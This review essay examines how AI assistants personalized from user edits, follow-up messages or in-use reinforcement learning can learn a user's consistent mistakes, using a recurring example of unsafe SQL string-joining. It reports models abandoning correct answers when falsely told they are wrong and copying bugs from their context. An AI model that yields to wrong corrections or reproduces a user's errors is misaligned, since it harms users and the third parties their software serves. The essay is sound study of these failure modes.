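When the edits to summaries were partial, imitation hardly helped. This fits the researchers' theory, because a model that copies half-fixed text also copies what the user didn't fix. Preference training worked better with partial edits, but with thorough edits to summaries it did worse than no training. Combining the two worked best for summaries. The researchers did not run the cost method, because the cautious version of f that their theory requires is impractical to compute.

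### Why a consistent mistake counts as correct

Misra and colleagues judge all three methods by how close they come to the same ideal model, the one that minimizes expected edit cost plus the KL penalty. We can work out what this model does. For a single request x, it chooses the probabilities π(y|x) that minimize

```
Σ π(y|x) · ( c(x,y) + β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] )
```

where the sum runs over all possible responses and c(x,y) is the amount of editing this user would do to y on average. The probabilities have to add up to 1. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add a term μ(Σ π(y|x) − 1), where μ is a constant to be found later. Taking the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) and setting it to zero gives

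```
c(x,y) + β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β + μ = 0
```

The last two terms are the same for every response. The logarithm must therefore equal −c(x,y)/β plus a constant, and taking the exponential of both sides gives the optimum:

```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(−c(x,y)/β) / Z(x)
```

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each response and shrinks it according to how much this user would edit that response.

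When β is 3.5, the prepared statement gets a weight of 0.9 × exp(−19/3.5), or about 0.004, and the joined string gets 0.1 × exp(−1/3.5), or about 0.075. The ideal assistant writes each one in proportion to its weight, so it writes the joined string 95% of the time.

The formula depends only on the reference model and this user's edits. The reference model may have picked up some tendency to write safe code in training, but nothing else in the formula reflects an expert standard. Apart from the reference model's influence, the best response is the one this user would leave unedited. If she makes the same mistake every time, the mistake is correct under this formula, and an assistant that adopts it gets closer to the formula's ideal.

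Edit cost also measures the size of a change and ignores its consequences. Replacing a prepared statement with a joined string changes as many tokens as the reverse, so a programmer who makes a query insecure and a security expert who fixes it can produce the same edit cost. Suppose a doctor changes a dose in a draft from 5 mg to 50 mg, which changes 1 token, and turns a paragraph into bullet points, which changes 30. With β at 3.5, an edit cost of 1 reduces a response's weight by about a quarter, while a cost of 30 reduces it more than 5,000-fold. The assistant will quickly learn to use bullet points but learn very little from the dose change. That is good if the doctor got the dose wrong, but bad if she was correcting a dangerous error in the draft.

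### Do users edit toward better work?

Misra and colleagues' proofs for imitation and preference training rest on an assumption about how people edit. Write q(y'|x,y) for the probability that the user turns draft y into y'. The assumption, which the researchers call the balance equation, is

```
q(y'|x,y) / q(y|x,y') = π*(y'|x) / π*(y|x)
```

If the ideal model is three times as likely to write one response as another, the user must be three times as likely to edit the second into the first as the reverse. The user must also have at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the ideal model's top response. Under these conditions, Misra and colleagues prove that each round of editing removes at least a share γ of the distance between the current mix of responses and the ideal one. If γ is 0.3, a distance of 0.8 falls to at most 0.56 after one round and about 0.39 after two.

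Edits can meet both conditions and still make responses worse, as our programmer's do. She is 19 times as likely to turn a prepared statement into a joined string as to do the reverse (95% against 5%), and in the last calculation the ideal model was 19 times as likely to write the joined string. Her γ is 0.95, so her edits approach the ideal very quickly, and the ideal is an unsafe query. The assumption requires her edits to be consistent but not correct, because the ideal is calculated from those same edits.

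Misra and colleagues assume that users' edits are of reasonable quality because users have a stake in solving their own problem, whereas the labels that companies buy from hired annotators usually need checking. This is a fair point about carelessness, since someone about to send an email under her own name has more reason to read carefully than an annotator with hundreds of pairs to label.

But having a stake in the outcome motivates people to get things right without giving them the knowledge to do it. Our programmer wants her site to be secure, but she still makes the unsafe edit to the query. Likewise, a bonus for accuracy didn't clearly help the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Other people may also have more at stake than the user, such as the customers whose balances an attacker could read.

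The experiments don't test this reasoning, because the simulated users differed only in style and in how thoroughly they edited. Misra and colleagues leave a study with real people to future work.

### Learning from what the user says next

Many people correct a chatbot by writing another message instead of editing its answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues train models on these messages using *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

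Suppose the programmer asks for a query, gets a prepared statement and replies, "just use a plain string here." The training software goes back to her original request and adds her reply to the prompt, with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. It doesn't generate a new answer. Instead, it goes through the *old* answer token by token and checks how probable each token is with and without her reply. The difference, which the researchers call the token's advantage, is

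```
A_i = log[ π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) ]
```

where y_i is the token at position i and o is her reply. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model originally gave the question mark in the prepared statement a probability of 0.8, and gives it 0.1 after reading her reply. The advantage is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so training discourages question marks in queries like this one. Tokens that her reply doesn't affect keep an advantage near zero. In the paper's own example, a user asks for only YES or NO, gets a full sentence and complains, which lowers the probability of the extra words.

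Her mistake affects the model through how it interprets her reply, so in principle the model need not adopt it. A model that has learned about SQL injection might lower the question mark's probability only from 0.8 to 0.7, which gives an advantage of about −0.1 and hardly changes the model. The method depends on the model interpreting feedback sensibly, and Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that a model's answers are often better once it has seen the follow-up.

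This isn't always so. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested how a chemistry model responds when told its answer is wrong, whether or not it is. Depending on the stage of training, the model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. The experiment didn't train the model on this feedback, but self-distillation would make such compliance lasting. A model may be even more likely to comply with our programmer, since the request is for a particular kind of code.

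Some messages that have nothing to do with the answer also change the model slightly. When users moved on to an unrelated topic, most advantages were close to zero, but some were slightly positive, especially for tokens the model had been unsure about. If the programmer gets a joined string and then asks about something else, training may slightly reinforce that answer, as if the programmer had approved of it.

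Kleine Buening and colleagues found few signs of harm when they trained models on real conversations from many users. All four models improved after training on 14,000 conversations from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, keeping about 3% of the original. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on the test of general requests but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard math and coding problems. With a random sample of unfiltered conversations, the larger Qwen3-8B improved less on general requests, from 49.3% to 50.7%, and fell from 14.0% to 13.4% on math and coding. These scores come from pooled data, so they don't show how one person's repeated errors would affect an assistant.

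The researchers also give an idealized proof that the method maximizes the user's *latent reward*, a hidden score for how much the user values each outcome. The proof makes two assumptions. One is that the user tends to send messages that she values highly. If r(x,y,o) is her reward for replying o to answer y, then

```
p(o|x,y) = p(o|x) · exp(r(x,y,o)) / Z(x,y)
```

where Z(x,y) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The other is that the model updates on her reply exactly as Bayes' rule says it should:

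```
π(y|x,o) / π(y|x) = p(o|x,y) / p(o|x)
```

Substituting the first equation into the second and taking logarithms gives

```
log[ π(y|x,o) / π(y|x) ] = r(x,y,o) − log Z(x,y)
```

The left-hand side is the advantage for the whole answer. The right-hand side, averaged over the replies she might send, is her reward for the answer minus a normalizing term. That term also varies with the answer, so even under these assumptions a higher advantage doesn't always mean a higher reward.

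How reassuring this is depends on what the reward stands for. If it stands for whatever she asks for in her messages, the proof shows that the model learns to write joined strings, because she keeps asking for them. If it stands for what she would want on reflection, a secure site, then her messages don't follow her reward. The first assumption then fails, so the proof doesn't show that the assistant will learn what she would want if she knew about the attack.

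When Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted models to individual users, a language model again simulated the user. For a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. A programmer could therefore probably retrain her assistant by changing how she reacts, but only once she has found out about SQL injection.

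The researchers did not test a mistaken user here either. They told the simulated user to comment only on the preferences in its profile, and told the model that judged the answers "Do NOT judge factual correctness." They acknowledge that the method by itself can't distinguish harmless feedback from feedback meant to corrupt the model. One remedy they suggest is to add principles to the prompt for interpreting what users say.

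*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) combines self-distillation with written notes. Its system, HypReflect, keeps several guesses about the user's preferences, rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and regularly compares guesses from different conversations to merge or drop them. The version that also kept summaries of past conversations beat plain self-distillation in all nine comparisons, across three models and three tasks. Simpler systems that revised a single set of notes often did worse than plain self-distillation, partly because errors in the notes carried over from one revision to the next.

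Comparing guesses across conversations should help remove accidental ones, such as a preference inferred from one odd request. It is less likely to remove a bad habit that the user repeats. Our programmer's preference for joined strings shows up in every conversation about databases, so it would probably get a confidence of 5. The experiments scored how well answers matched the user's preferences or choices, so a system that had learned a habit perfectly would score well even if the habit was bad.

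### Training while the assistant is in use

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that carries out tasks on a person's computer. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains the assistant's underlying model while people use it. After each action, a second model acts as a judge. It reads the user's reply or the program output that follows and produces up to two training signals.

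The *evaluative signal* is a score of +1, −1 or 0 for the action. Almost every action can get a score, but the score contains little information. The *directive signal* is a hint of one to three sentences on how the action could have been better. The judge writes one only if the reply contains a useful correction. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and trains the model toward the resulting token probabilities, much as in self-distillation. To keep training stable, the judge writes several hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. The system also limits how much any one token's probability can change.

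Our programmer's mistake would affect both signals. The judge is told to check whether the action fulfilled the user's intent, and its instructions include the line "A change request IS negative feedback". When she asks for a plain string, the prepared statement should get −1, and the judge may add a hint such as "build the query as a simple string." When the assistant complies and she moves on to the next task, the joined string gets +1. Running the code doesn't correct these scores, because the judge is also told to count output without errors as a success, and an unsafe query runs without errors until someone attacks it.

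Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users who worked on grade-school math problems. A student wanted homework solutions that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments, and a teacher wanted friendly ones. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the assistant satisfied a user's preference with its first response in three sessions in a row. These are the averages over the three users, in five trials:

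| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training took about 10 sessions only when the three users shared a model. When each user had a separate model, it took about as long as the two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, did. Sharing sped up learning, but it would also expose each user to the others' mistakes, because everyone's feedback changes the same weights.

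Ten sessions is fast, but the preferences were easy to satisfy. A grading comment counted as detailed enough if it had at least 100 tokens, and as friendly if it used phrases such as "well done!" In one example, the assistant's comment before training was "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it wrote several paragraphs of praise with emojis. A long or friendly comment can still contain wrong math, which the session count doesn't measure.

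The simulated users also could not introduce substantive mistakes. The researchers told the teaching assistant and the teacher that they knew nothing about the homework, and barred them from mentioning any numbers, steps or answers. The student could only ask for a different kind of explanation. Wang and colleagues list "misleading corrections" among the main unsolved problems for real use because such corrections could poison the model, and call for stronger filtering of the training data. The tests were also short, with no more than 72 sessions per user. *Learning through Discernment* examines when learning during use starts to make a model worse.

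## Do assistants copy mistakes already present in a user's work?

An assistant can repeat a user's mistakes just from seeing the user's work, before it has learned anything from the user's reactions. Suppose our programmer opens a file that contains queries built by joining strings and asks a new assistant, with no memory or adapter, to add another. The existing queries are part of the assistant's input, so they affect what it writes.

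In its basic training, a model learns to continue a text as the text's apparent author would. Imagine that 80% of the authors in the training data are careful and join strings in 5% of their queries, while the other 20% are careless and do so in 90%. In an empty file, the probability that the next query is a joined string is

```
0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 22%
```

If the file already contains one joined string, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a careless author from 20% to 0.18/0.22, or about 82%. The next query then has about a 75% chance of being a joined string, which rises to 89% after two joined strings. A model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training it to predict text pushes it toward similar answers. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, calls the result unwanted imitation. Buggy code in the training data tends to come before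 more buggy code, so a model that predicts the data well will add bugs to a buggy file.

Developers then train assistants to be helpful, which works against the tendency to copy mistakes. But matching the surrounding code is often helpful too. Our programmer rejected the first prepared statement mostly because it didn't match the rest of her file. The ability that lets an assistant follow her naming and layout also leads it to build queries by joining strings, as she does.

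OpenAI reported early signs that models imitate mistakes in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a code model largely unrelated to the later agent of the same name. The researchers told Codex to write correct code and showed it either good examples or examples with subtle bugs. It wrote more bugs after the buggy examples, even though its results with the good ones showed it could do better. Larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between the two conditions grew with model size. This is what we'd expect if larger models are better at recognizing what kind of author wrote the code they are continuing.

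### Copying, or just a harder task?

Errors in the input could also make the output worse without being copied. If the programmer's existing code has a faulty function, new code that relies on it may fail even if the assistant writes it well. Unusual input might also confuse the model. The Codex researchers thought such confusion was unlikely to be a large factor, because the bugs in their tests were common slips, such as a count that is off by one, and the training data contained plenty of poor code.

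The explanations predict different things about the programmer's next query:

| Explanation | What the assistant writes | If her old queries were not in the input |
|---|---|---|
| It copies her error | Another joined string, even where a prepared statement would work | It goes back to prepared statements |
| Her error makes the task harder | Code that fails because it has to work with the faulty part | It does better |
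| It learned the error in training | A joined string | It still writes a joined string |
| Irrelevant material distracts it | Some unrelated mistake | It does better |

Removing the faulty material is not enough to show copying, because three of the four explanations predict that the assistant will improve. Researchers also have to check whether the assistant makes the *same* mistake as the user where it could have avoided it.

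The best-known early experiment fails this test. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took correct solutions to short programming problems, reversed one operator (changing a plus to a minus, for example), cut the program off somewhere after the change, and had the model write the rest. This gave 1,896 test cases. A second set used real mistakes from programs that people had submitted to coding contests and later corrected.

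CodeGen-2B, the best of the four models in the main comparison, passed all the tests 54.9% of the time when it continued the correct code and 3.1% of the time when it continued the altered code. Given only the description of the problem, it passed 9.3% of the time, so it did worse with the altered code than with no code. On the real mistakes, its pass rate fell from 37.8% to 4.3%.

Dinh and colleagues had a model complete programs that already contained a bug. When they read the programs that failed, they found that in 90% of cases the model had not reacted to the bug and had written the same kinds of continuation as it did for the correct code. In one problem, for example, a program should add each transaction to a running total. If the altered line subtracts instead, and the model continues as it would have from the correct line, the finished program is wrong. The model overlooks the existing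 mistake but doesn't repeat it in its own lines. The test was hard by design, because the model could only add code after the bug, not fix the bug itself.

Copying a user's error can do her more harm than overlooking it. If the assistant overlooks the joined string in her login page, her site still has only the one security hole it started with, but if it copies the joined string into every page it writes, the site soon has dozens.

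### Mistakes that the model already knew

A model can also reproduce a human mistake that isn't in its input. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real errors in Java projects. They gave each model the code before the buggy line, asked it to continue, and compared the first line it wrote with the buggy original and the later fix.

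On average, each model wrote about as many lines resembling the bug (149) as lines resembling the fix (151). GPT-4o wrote the original buggy line word for word in 152 cases and the fixed line in 151, and 83% of its buggy lines were exact copies. The researchers report that exact copies made up an average of 44% of buggy lines across models, although the counts in their table give about 40%.

The models could not have copied these bugs from the prompt, because the prompt stopped just before them. Guo and colleagues think the models had memorized them from public code. Their second test supports this for GPT-4o. On a collection of more recent bugs, which the model was less likely to have seen in training, only about 21% of its buggy lines were exact copies. It still wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones.

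Memorization doesn't fully explain why models reproduce bugs. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took 16,899 one-line Java bugs with their fixes and checked whether each version appeared in a large public collection of code on which the models had trained. For 67% of the pairs, neither version did. The models wrote the buggy line more often than the fix whether the training data contained both versions, one or neither. They did so most often when the data contained only the bug. Having only the fix in the data helped very little.

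One reason may be that the mistakes fit the surrounding code well, since a programmer wrote each of them in that exact place and nobody noticed for a while. Yet the models also had some information that favored the fix. When the researchers compared the least probable token in each version, the fix's token was more probable in 76–79% of the pairs that were absent from the training data. Other measures favored the fix only slightly.

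Someone looking for inherited mistakes can compare the model with the reference model to check whether a joined string came from the original training, but only if the reference model gets the same request without the programmer's files in the input. If her files are included, even a model that never trained on her data may copy from them.

### Has the problem shrunk in newer models?

Recent studies still find that assistants copy existing mistakes. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested four models on adapting existing code to a new program, where parts of it no longer fit. The models often overlooked the mismatched parts and copied them into their own versions.

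*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a user's mistakes. In one condition, the user asks for help with a problem and includes a wrong answer they believe is right. In another, the conversation contains the assistant's own earlier mistakes, which the user has not corrected. Across Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, these mistakes cut performance by 38% on problems about shapes and by 40% on programming problems. The programming problems were ones each model had already failed once, so the drop may be smaller on routine code.

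The researchers also tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions, which make copying easier to recognize. They planted a randomly chosen wrong option in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong answers matched the planted one. If the planted answer had only confused the models, about a third of their wrong answers on a four-option question would have matched it by chance. Copying is the likely explanation, because a randomly chosen option was often not a mistake the model would have made by itself.

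Performance fell by at least another 14% when the conversation contained five repeated mistakes instead of one. This is a problem for our programmer, whose files contain the same mistake many times. In a small test with five programming problems, the models also tended to repeat a *correct* solution they had seen, even though other approaches would have worked. They seem to copy what they have seen, whether or not it is correct.

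Some evidence suggests that reasoning before answering helps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, in long tasks where models see their own earlier answers, they made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes. Larger models were no better. But when the researchers let Qwen3 models think before each answer, the effect disappeared, even with a history that was entirely wrong. Reasoning doesn't always prevent the problem, though. Nam and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro to think in their experiments, and when Guo and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it also wrote nearly as many buggy lines as correct ones.

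The early and recent results don't show whether the effect has shrunk. CodeGen-2B lost over 90% of its performance in 2023 and the 2026 models lost about 40%, but the two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of mistakes, and CodeGen-2B mostly overlooked the errors instead of copying them. Measuring a trend would require running the same test on old and new models.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that removing errors from an assistant's input does not always help. The researchers stopped AI agents partway through planning tasks, at 319 points where the agent had already saved a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, with one of several versions of the history. The researchers measured how many of the next two or three entries that needed fixing or filling in were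 correct at the end.

| What the new model saw | Entries it got right |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| The history, rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |
| The original history and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original history and a note that named the error and gave the correct value | 66% |

The rewritten history worked worst, even though it showed the correct value and hid the wrong one. This suggests that the models were not simply copying whatever value they saw. One possible reason is that the new model treated that entry as finished and left it alone, although the wrong value was still in the saved plan. The researchers found something similar in a second set of tasks. A false report that a database change had succeeded lowered the success rate to 28%, compared with 45% when the report truthfully said that the change had failed.

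An agent made these mistakes, not a user, so the figures don't apply directly. Still, our programmer's assistant could have the same problem. If its notes say that the site now uses prepared statements, but one old page still builds queries by joining strings, the assistant may never check that page. A note such as "the login page joins strings, which is unsafe" would probably help her more than a cleaned-up history.

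### When the user's history is a distraction

In the cases so far, the assistant was given material that contained a mistake. Personalized assistants also draw on old conversations that may be unrelated to the question, and these can cause errors even if the user has made no mistakes.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, define an error caused by personalization as one that the model makes with the user's history but not without it. If x is the question, u is the history and y_gold is the correct answer, then

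```
Hall(x,u) = 1  if the most likely answer to x alone is y_gold
               and the most likely answer to x with u is not y_gold
Hall(x,u) = 0  otherwise
```

"Hall" is short for hallucination, the usual term for a fluent but false answer. The definition is useful because it excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway. But it includes any other wrong answer, whether the model adopted the user's false belief or merely lost track of the question.

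To measure such errors, the researchers built PFQABench, a set of 1,000 questions for 500 simulated or recorded chat histories. Half are personal questions that need the history, and half are factual questions with the same correct answer for everyone. For each history, they looked for factual questions that were on similar topics but that the history could not answer, because they expected these to be the most confusing.

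Researchers tested four ways of adding a user's history to the input, using three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%. The models seem to have known many of the answers, since suppressing the history's effect inside the model raised accuracy to between 75% and 86% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and method. Adding more of the history made the factual answers less accurate.

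Part of this large drop may come from the prompts, which told the models to answer "based on" the chat history or a summary of it, even when the history contained nothing relevant. A model that followed this instruction would look for an answer in the wrong place. A commercial assistant that first checks whether past chats would help, as Google describes for Gemini, might do better.

PFQABench tests whether a user's history distracts the model when it answers factual questions. The history doesn't answer those questions, so the benchmark was not designed to include a user's wrong answer for the model to copy. Sun and colleagues warn that personalization can reinforce a user's misconceptions, which is plausible given Nam and colleagues' results, but PFQABench doesn't test this directly. A direct test would put the user's false belief into the history, then count how often the model repeated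 it and how often it gave some other wrong answer.

The researchers also asked whether such errors would spread to people who learn from a personalized assistant. They used small language models, with 1 or 3 billion parameters, as the learners. Each played a curious middle-school student, questioning a larger model about an unfamiliar fact until the student felt they understood it. The small model then used the conversation to answer the original question. Over 100 questions, learners with a personalized teacher scored 10.5% lower on average than learners with a standard one.

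However, the standard teacher was told to write a detailed, step-by-step explanation for a beginner, while the personalized teacher was told to write a concise answer based on the chat history. Some of the gap may therefore come from shorter explanations rather than personalization. A human student might also notice an odd answer and look it up, which the simulated learners could not do, or might trust a familiar assistant more than a small model would. The simulation is a reason to run the experiment with people, but it can't predict the size of the effect.

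### Models trained on one developer's code

A company could also train a model on a programmer's files instead of putting them into the input. The largest test of this is *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, by Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025). They collected the work of 136 developers at two open-source organizations, Apache and Spring, and trained a separate small model on each developer's older code. They then hid parts of that developer's 500 most recent additions and had the model fill them in.

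Training on one person's code usually helped, though the results varied widely. The share of gaps that the model filled exactly as the developer had rose from 28.8% to 60.0% for one Apache developer but fell from 21.4% to 18.6% for another. Models trained on the whole organization's code generally did better because they had far more examples. They improved significantly for 64% of the developers and got significantly worse for only one.

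But "better" here means closer to what the developer wrote. Giagnorio and colleagues counted exact matches and scored partial similarity, but neither measure shows whether the code works. As with edit cost, a model for our programmer would have scored better by joining strings. The researchers acknowledge that exact matching also penalizes correct code written differently.

The study therefore doesn't show whether the personalized models picked up their developers' bugs along with their style. The developers' code had also reached the main branch of established projects, so it was probably cleaner than the unfinished work that assistants usually handle. Researchers could find out by combining this design with Guo and colleagues' design. They would take lines that a developer got wrong and later fixed, train a model on that developer's earlier code, and check whether it writes the buggy version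 more often than it did before this training.

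## What have experiments with human trainers of robots and game agents shown?

People trained robots and game characters with praise and criticism long before they corrected chatbots. In *interactive reinforcement learning*, a person called the *trainer* rewards or corrects an agent while it acts. An *agent* is a program that chooses actions, and its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores an action. Rewards ordinarily come from the task, such as points in a game, but here some or all of them come from the trainer.

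Games also give researchers a score that doesn't depend on the trainer, which they rarely have for an email assistant. Researchers can use this score to check whether an agent that pleases its trainer also plays well.

### TAMER: feedback as a value to predict

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people train agents with a method called TAMER. The agent learns to predict how much the trainer will reward each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

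It describes each situation s and possible action a with a list of numbers, φ(s,a), and multiplies each number by a weight. The sum is its prediction, Ĥ(s,a). When the trainer gives feedback h, the weights w change:

```
w ← w + α · (h − Ĥ(s,a)) · φ(s,a)
```

Here α sets the size of the step. The prediction rises when feedback is above it and falls when feedback is below it. When the trainer gives no feedback, the prediction stays the same, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

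Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best programs that learned from the game alone cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Human feedback improved the agents quickly at first but then stopped helping, and most trainers quit by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

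Another 19 people trained an agent to rock a car back and forth until it could climb a hill. Agents trained by the five best trainers beat programs that learned without a person, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the program tuned for longer training. The researchers told the trainers what the score was but hid it from the agent, so TAMER treated whatever behavior the trainer rewarded most as the best.

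### COACH: feedback as a judgment of improvement

TAMER works best if an action earns the same feedback at the end of training as at the start. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people give feedback this way in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers rated every step from −50 to 50, on a scale labeled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

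The dog's behavior was fixed in advance. It did the task badly, passably or well in the first two runs, depending on the group, and in the third run every dog took the same passable detour. These are the average ratings for the first step of that detour:

| The dog's earlier behavior | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bad (walked across the green squares) | +9.8 |
| Passable (avoided them by a detour) | −18.3 |
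| Good (took the shortest allowed path) | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized it when it wasn't. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but both differed clearly from the first. Trainers therefore seem to become stricter as an agent improves.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH for trainers like these. It treats feedback as an estimate of an action's *advantage*, which in reinforcement learning usually means how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do:

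```
A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)
```

Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions its policy might choose. As the agent takes a good action more often, V rises toward Q and the advantage, Q − V, shrinks to zero, so a trainer can stop praising a behavior once the agent has learned it.

COACH doesn't store a prediction of the feedback. It changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

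```
θ ← θ + α · h · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)
```

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which changing θ raises the action's probability fastest. Any positive feedback makes the action more likely, and any negative feedback makes it less likely. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviors, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned only three of them and tended to forget old behaviors as it learned new ones.

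### How one careless trainer misleads both

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to stay still when it sees a ball. At first she gives +4 when it stays and, to be encouraging, +2 when it moves. Both methods learn that staying is better. Then she gets bored and gives +1 whatever the robot does.

With TAMER, the robot predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 2 for moving, so it stays. If each update closes half the gap between prediction and feedback, the first +1 lowers the prediction for staying to 2.5 and the next lowers it to 1.75. Moving now has the higher prediction, so the robot moves. Another +1 lowers that prediction to 1.5, and the robot goes back to staying. It keeps switching as both predictions approach 1.

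Suppose the robot is trained with COACH and already stays 90% of the time, a single number θ controls that probability, and α is 1. Faint praise of +1 for staying still raises the probability to about 91%. But a +1 for moving lowers it to about 79%, because COACH makes larger changes after unlikely actions. The robot stays nine times as often as it moves, so if both actions always earn +1, the changes to θ cancel out on average and the robot's behavior drifts randomly.

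The two methods differ even more if she gives +1 for staying and ignores mistakes. COACH keeps improving, but TAMER lowers its prediction for staying until the robot moves. The robot then keeps moving because her silence never lowers TAMER's prediction for moving. MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on their real robot, when a single mild reward for staying made it drive forward.

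Neither method protects against a trainer who is consistently wrong. If our programmer rewards every joined string and criticizes every prepared statement, TAMER predicts more reward for joined strings and COACH makes them more likely.

### What people use rewards for

Trainers also use rewards to communicate things that the agent can't interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. The trainers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, and Sophie's learning algorithm treated them that way.

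Many participants used rewards to guide what the agent, Sophie, did next, but the algorithm applied each reward to what she had just done. When Sophie faced the shelf, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or tray still sitting there. She hadn't done anything useful with it yet, so they were probably telling her to pick it up.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants already favored praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly. Some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people stopped criticizing her because she didn't visibly react.

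The researchers expected people to give less feedback over time, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Participants said they gave more rewards once they realized it was working. Other studies that MacGlashan and colleagues cite found that feedback tapers off. How often people give feedback may therefore depend on whether they can see the agent learning.

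### Simulated trainers who make mistakes

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often simulate the trainer. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built six simulated teachers who compare two short clips of an agent's behavior:

| Teacher | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
| Noisy | Usually prefers it, but less reliably when the clips are close |
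| Mistaken | Picks the wrong clip 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Doesn't choose if both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Calls a tie if the clips are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

All six start from the task's true reward. If r_t is the reward at step t of a clip with H steps, the teacher scores the clip and chooses between clips 1 and 2 as follows:

```
R = Σ γ^(H−t) · r_t

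P(prefers clip 1) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂))
```

A large β makes the teacher follow the scores closely, while β = 0 makes it choose at random. For the short-sighted teacher, γ is 0.9, so an event ten steps before the end counts only about 35% as much as the last step.

Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, a teacher who could skip or call a tie was more useful than a perfect teacher who always had to choose.

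Of the six teachers, the short-sighted one is most like our programmer, because it makes the same kind of error every time. But its errors come from inattention, and showing the important event at the end of the clip would fix them. None of the six has a false belief about what a good result looks like, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an algorithm can cope with a teacher who does.

### When an agent can outdo its trainer

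An agent that only imitates has little chance of doing better than the person it copies, since it also learns that person's consistent mistakes. An agent that learns from a person's judgments can do better, because people can often recognize good work that they couldn't produce. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each played two games of computer bowling and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. Every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score, though two games is a rough measure of someone's ability. The trainers could tell whether a throw was good by how many pins fell.

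Our programmer has no such view of her query. The joined string returns the right balance, so she would judge it good for the same reason she writes it.

An agent can also go beyond poor examples if someone ranks them. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, developed a method called T-REX for this. It uses much the same formula as B-Pref's teachers, but in reverse: it looks for a reward function that makes the given rankings probable. If demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, training minimizes

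```
− log [ exp(R̂_j) / (exp(R̂_i) + exp(R̂_j)) ]
```

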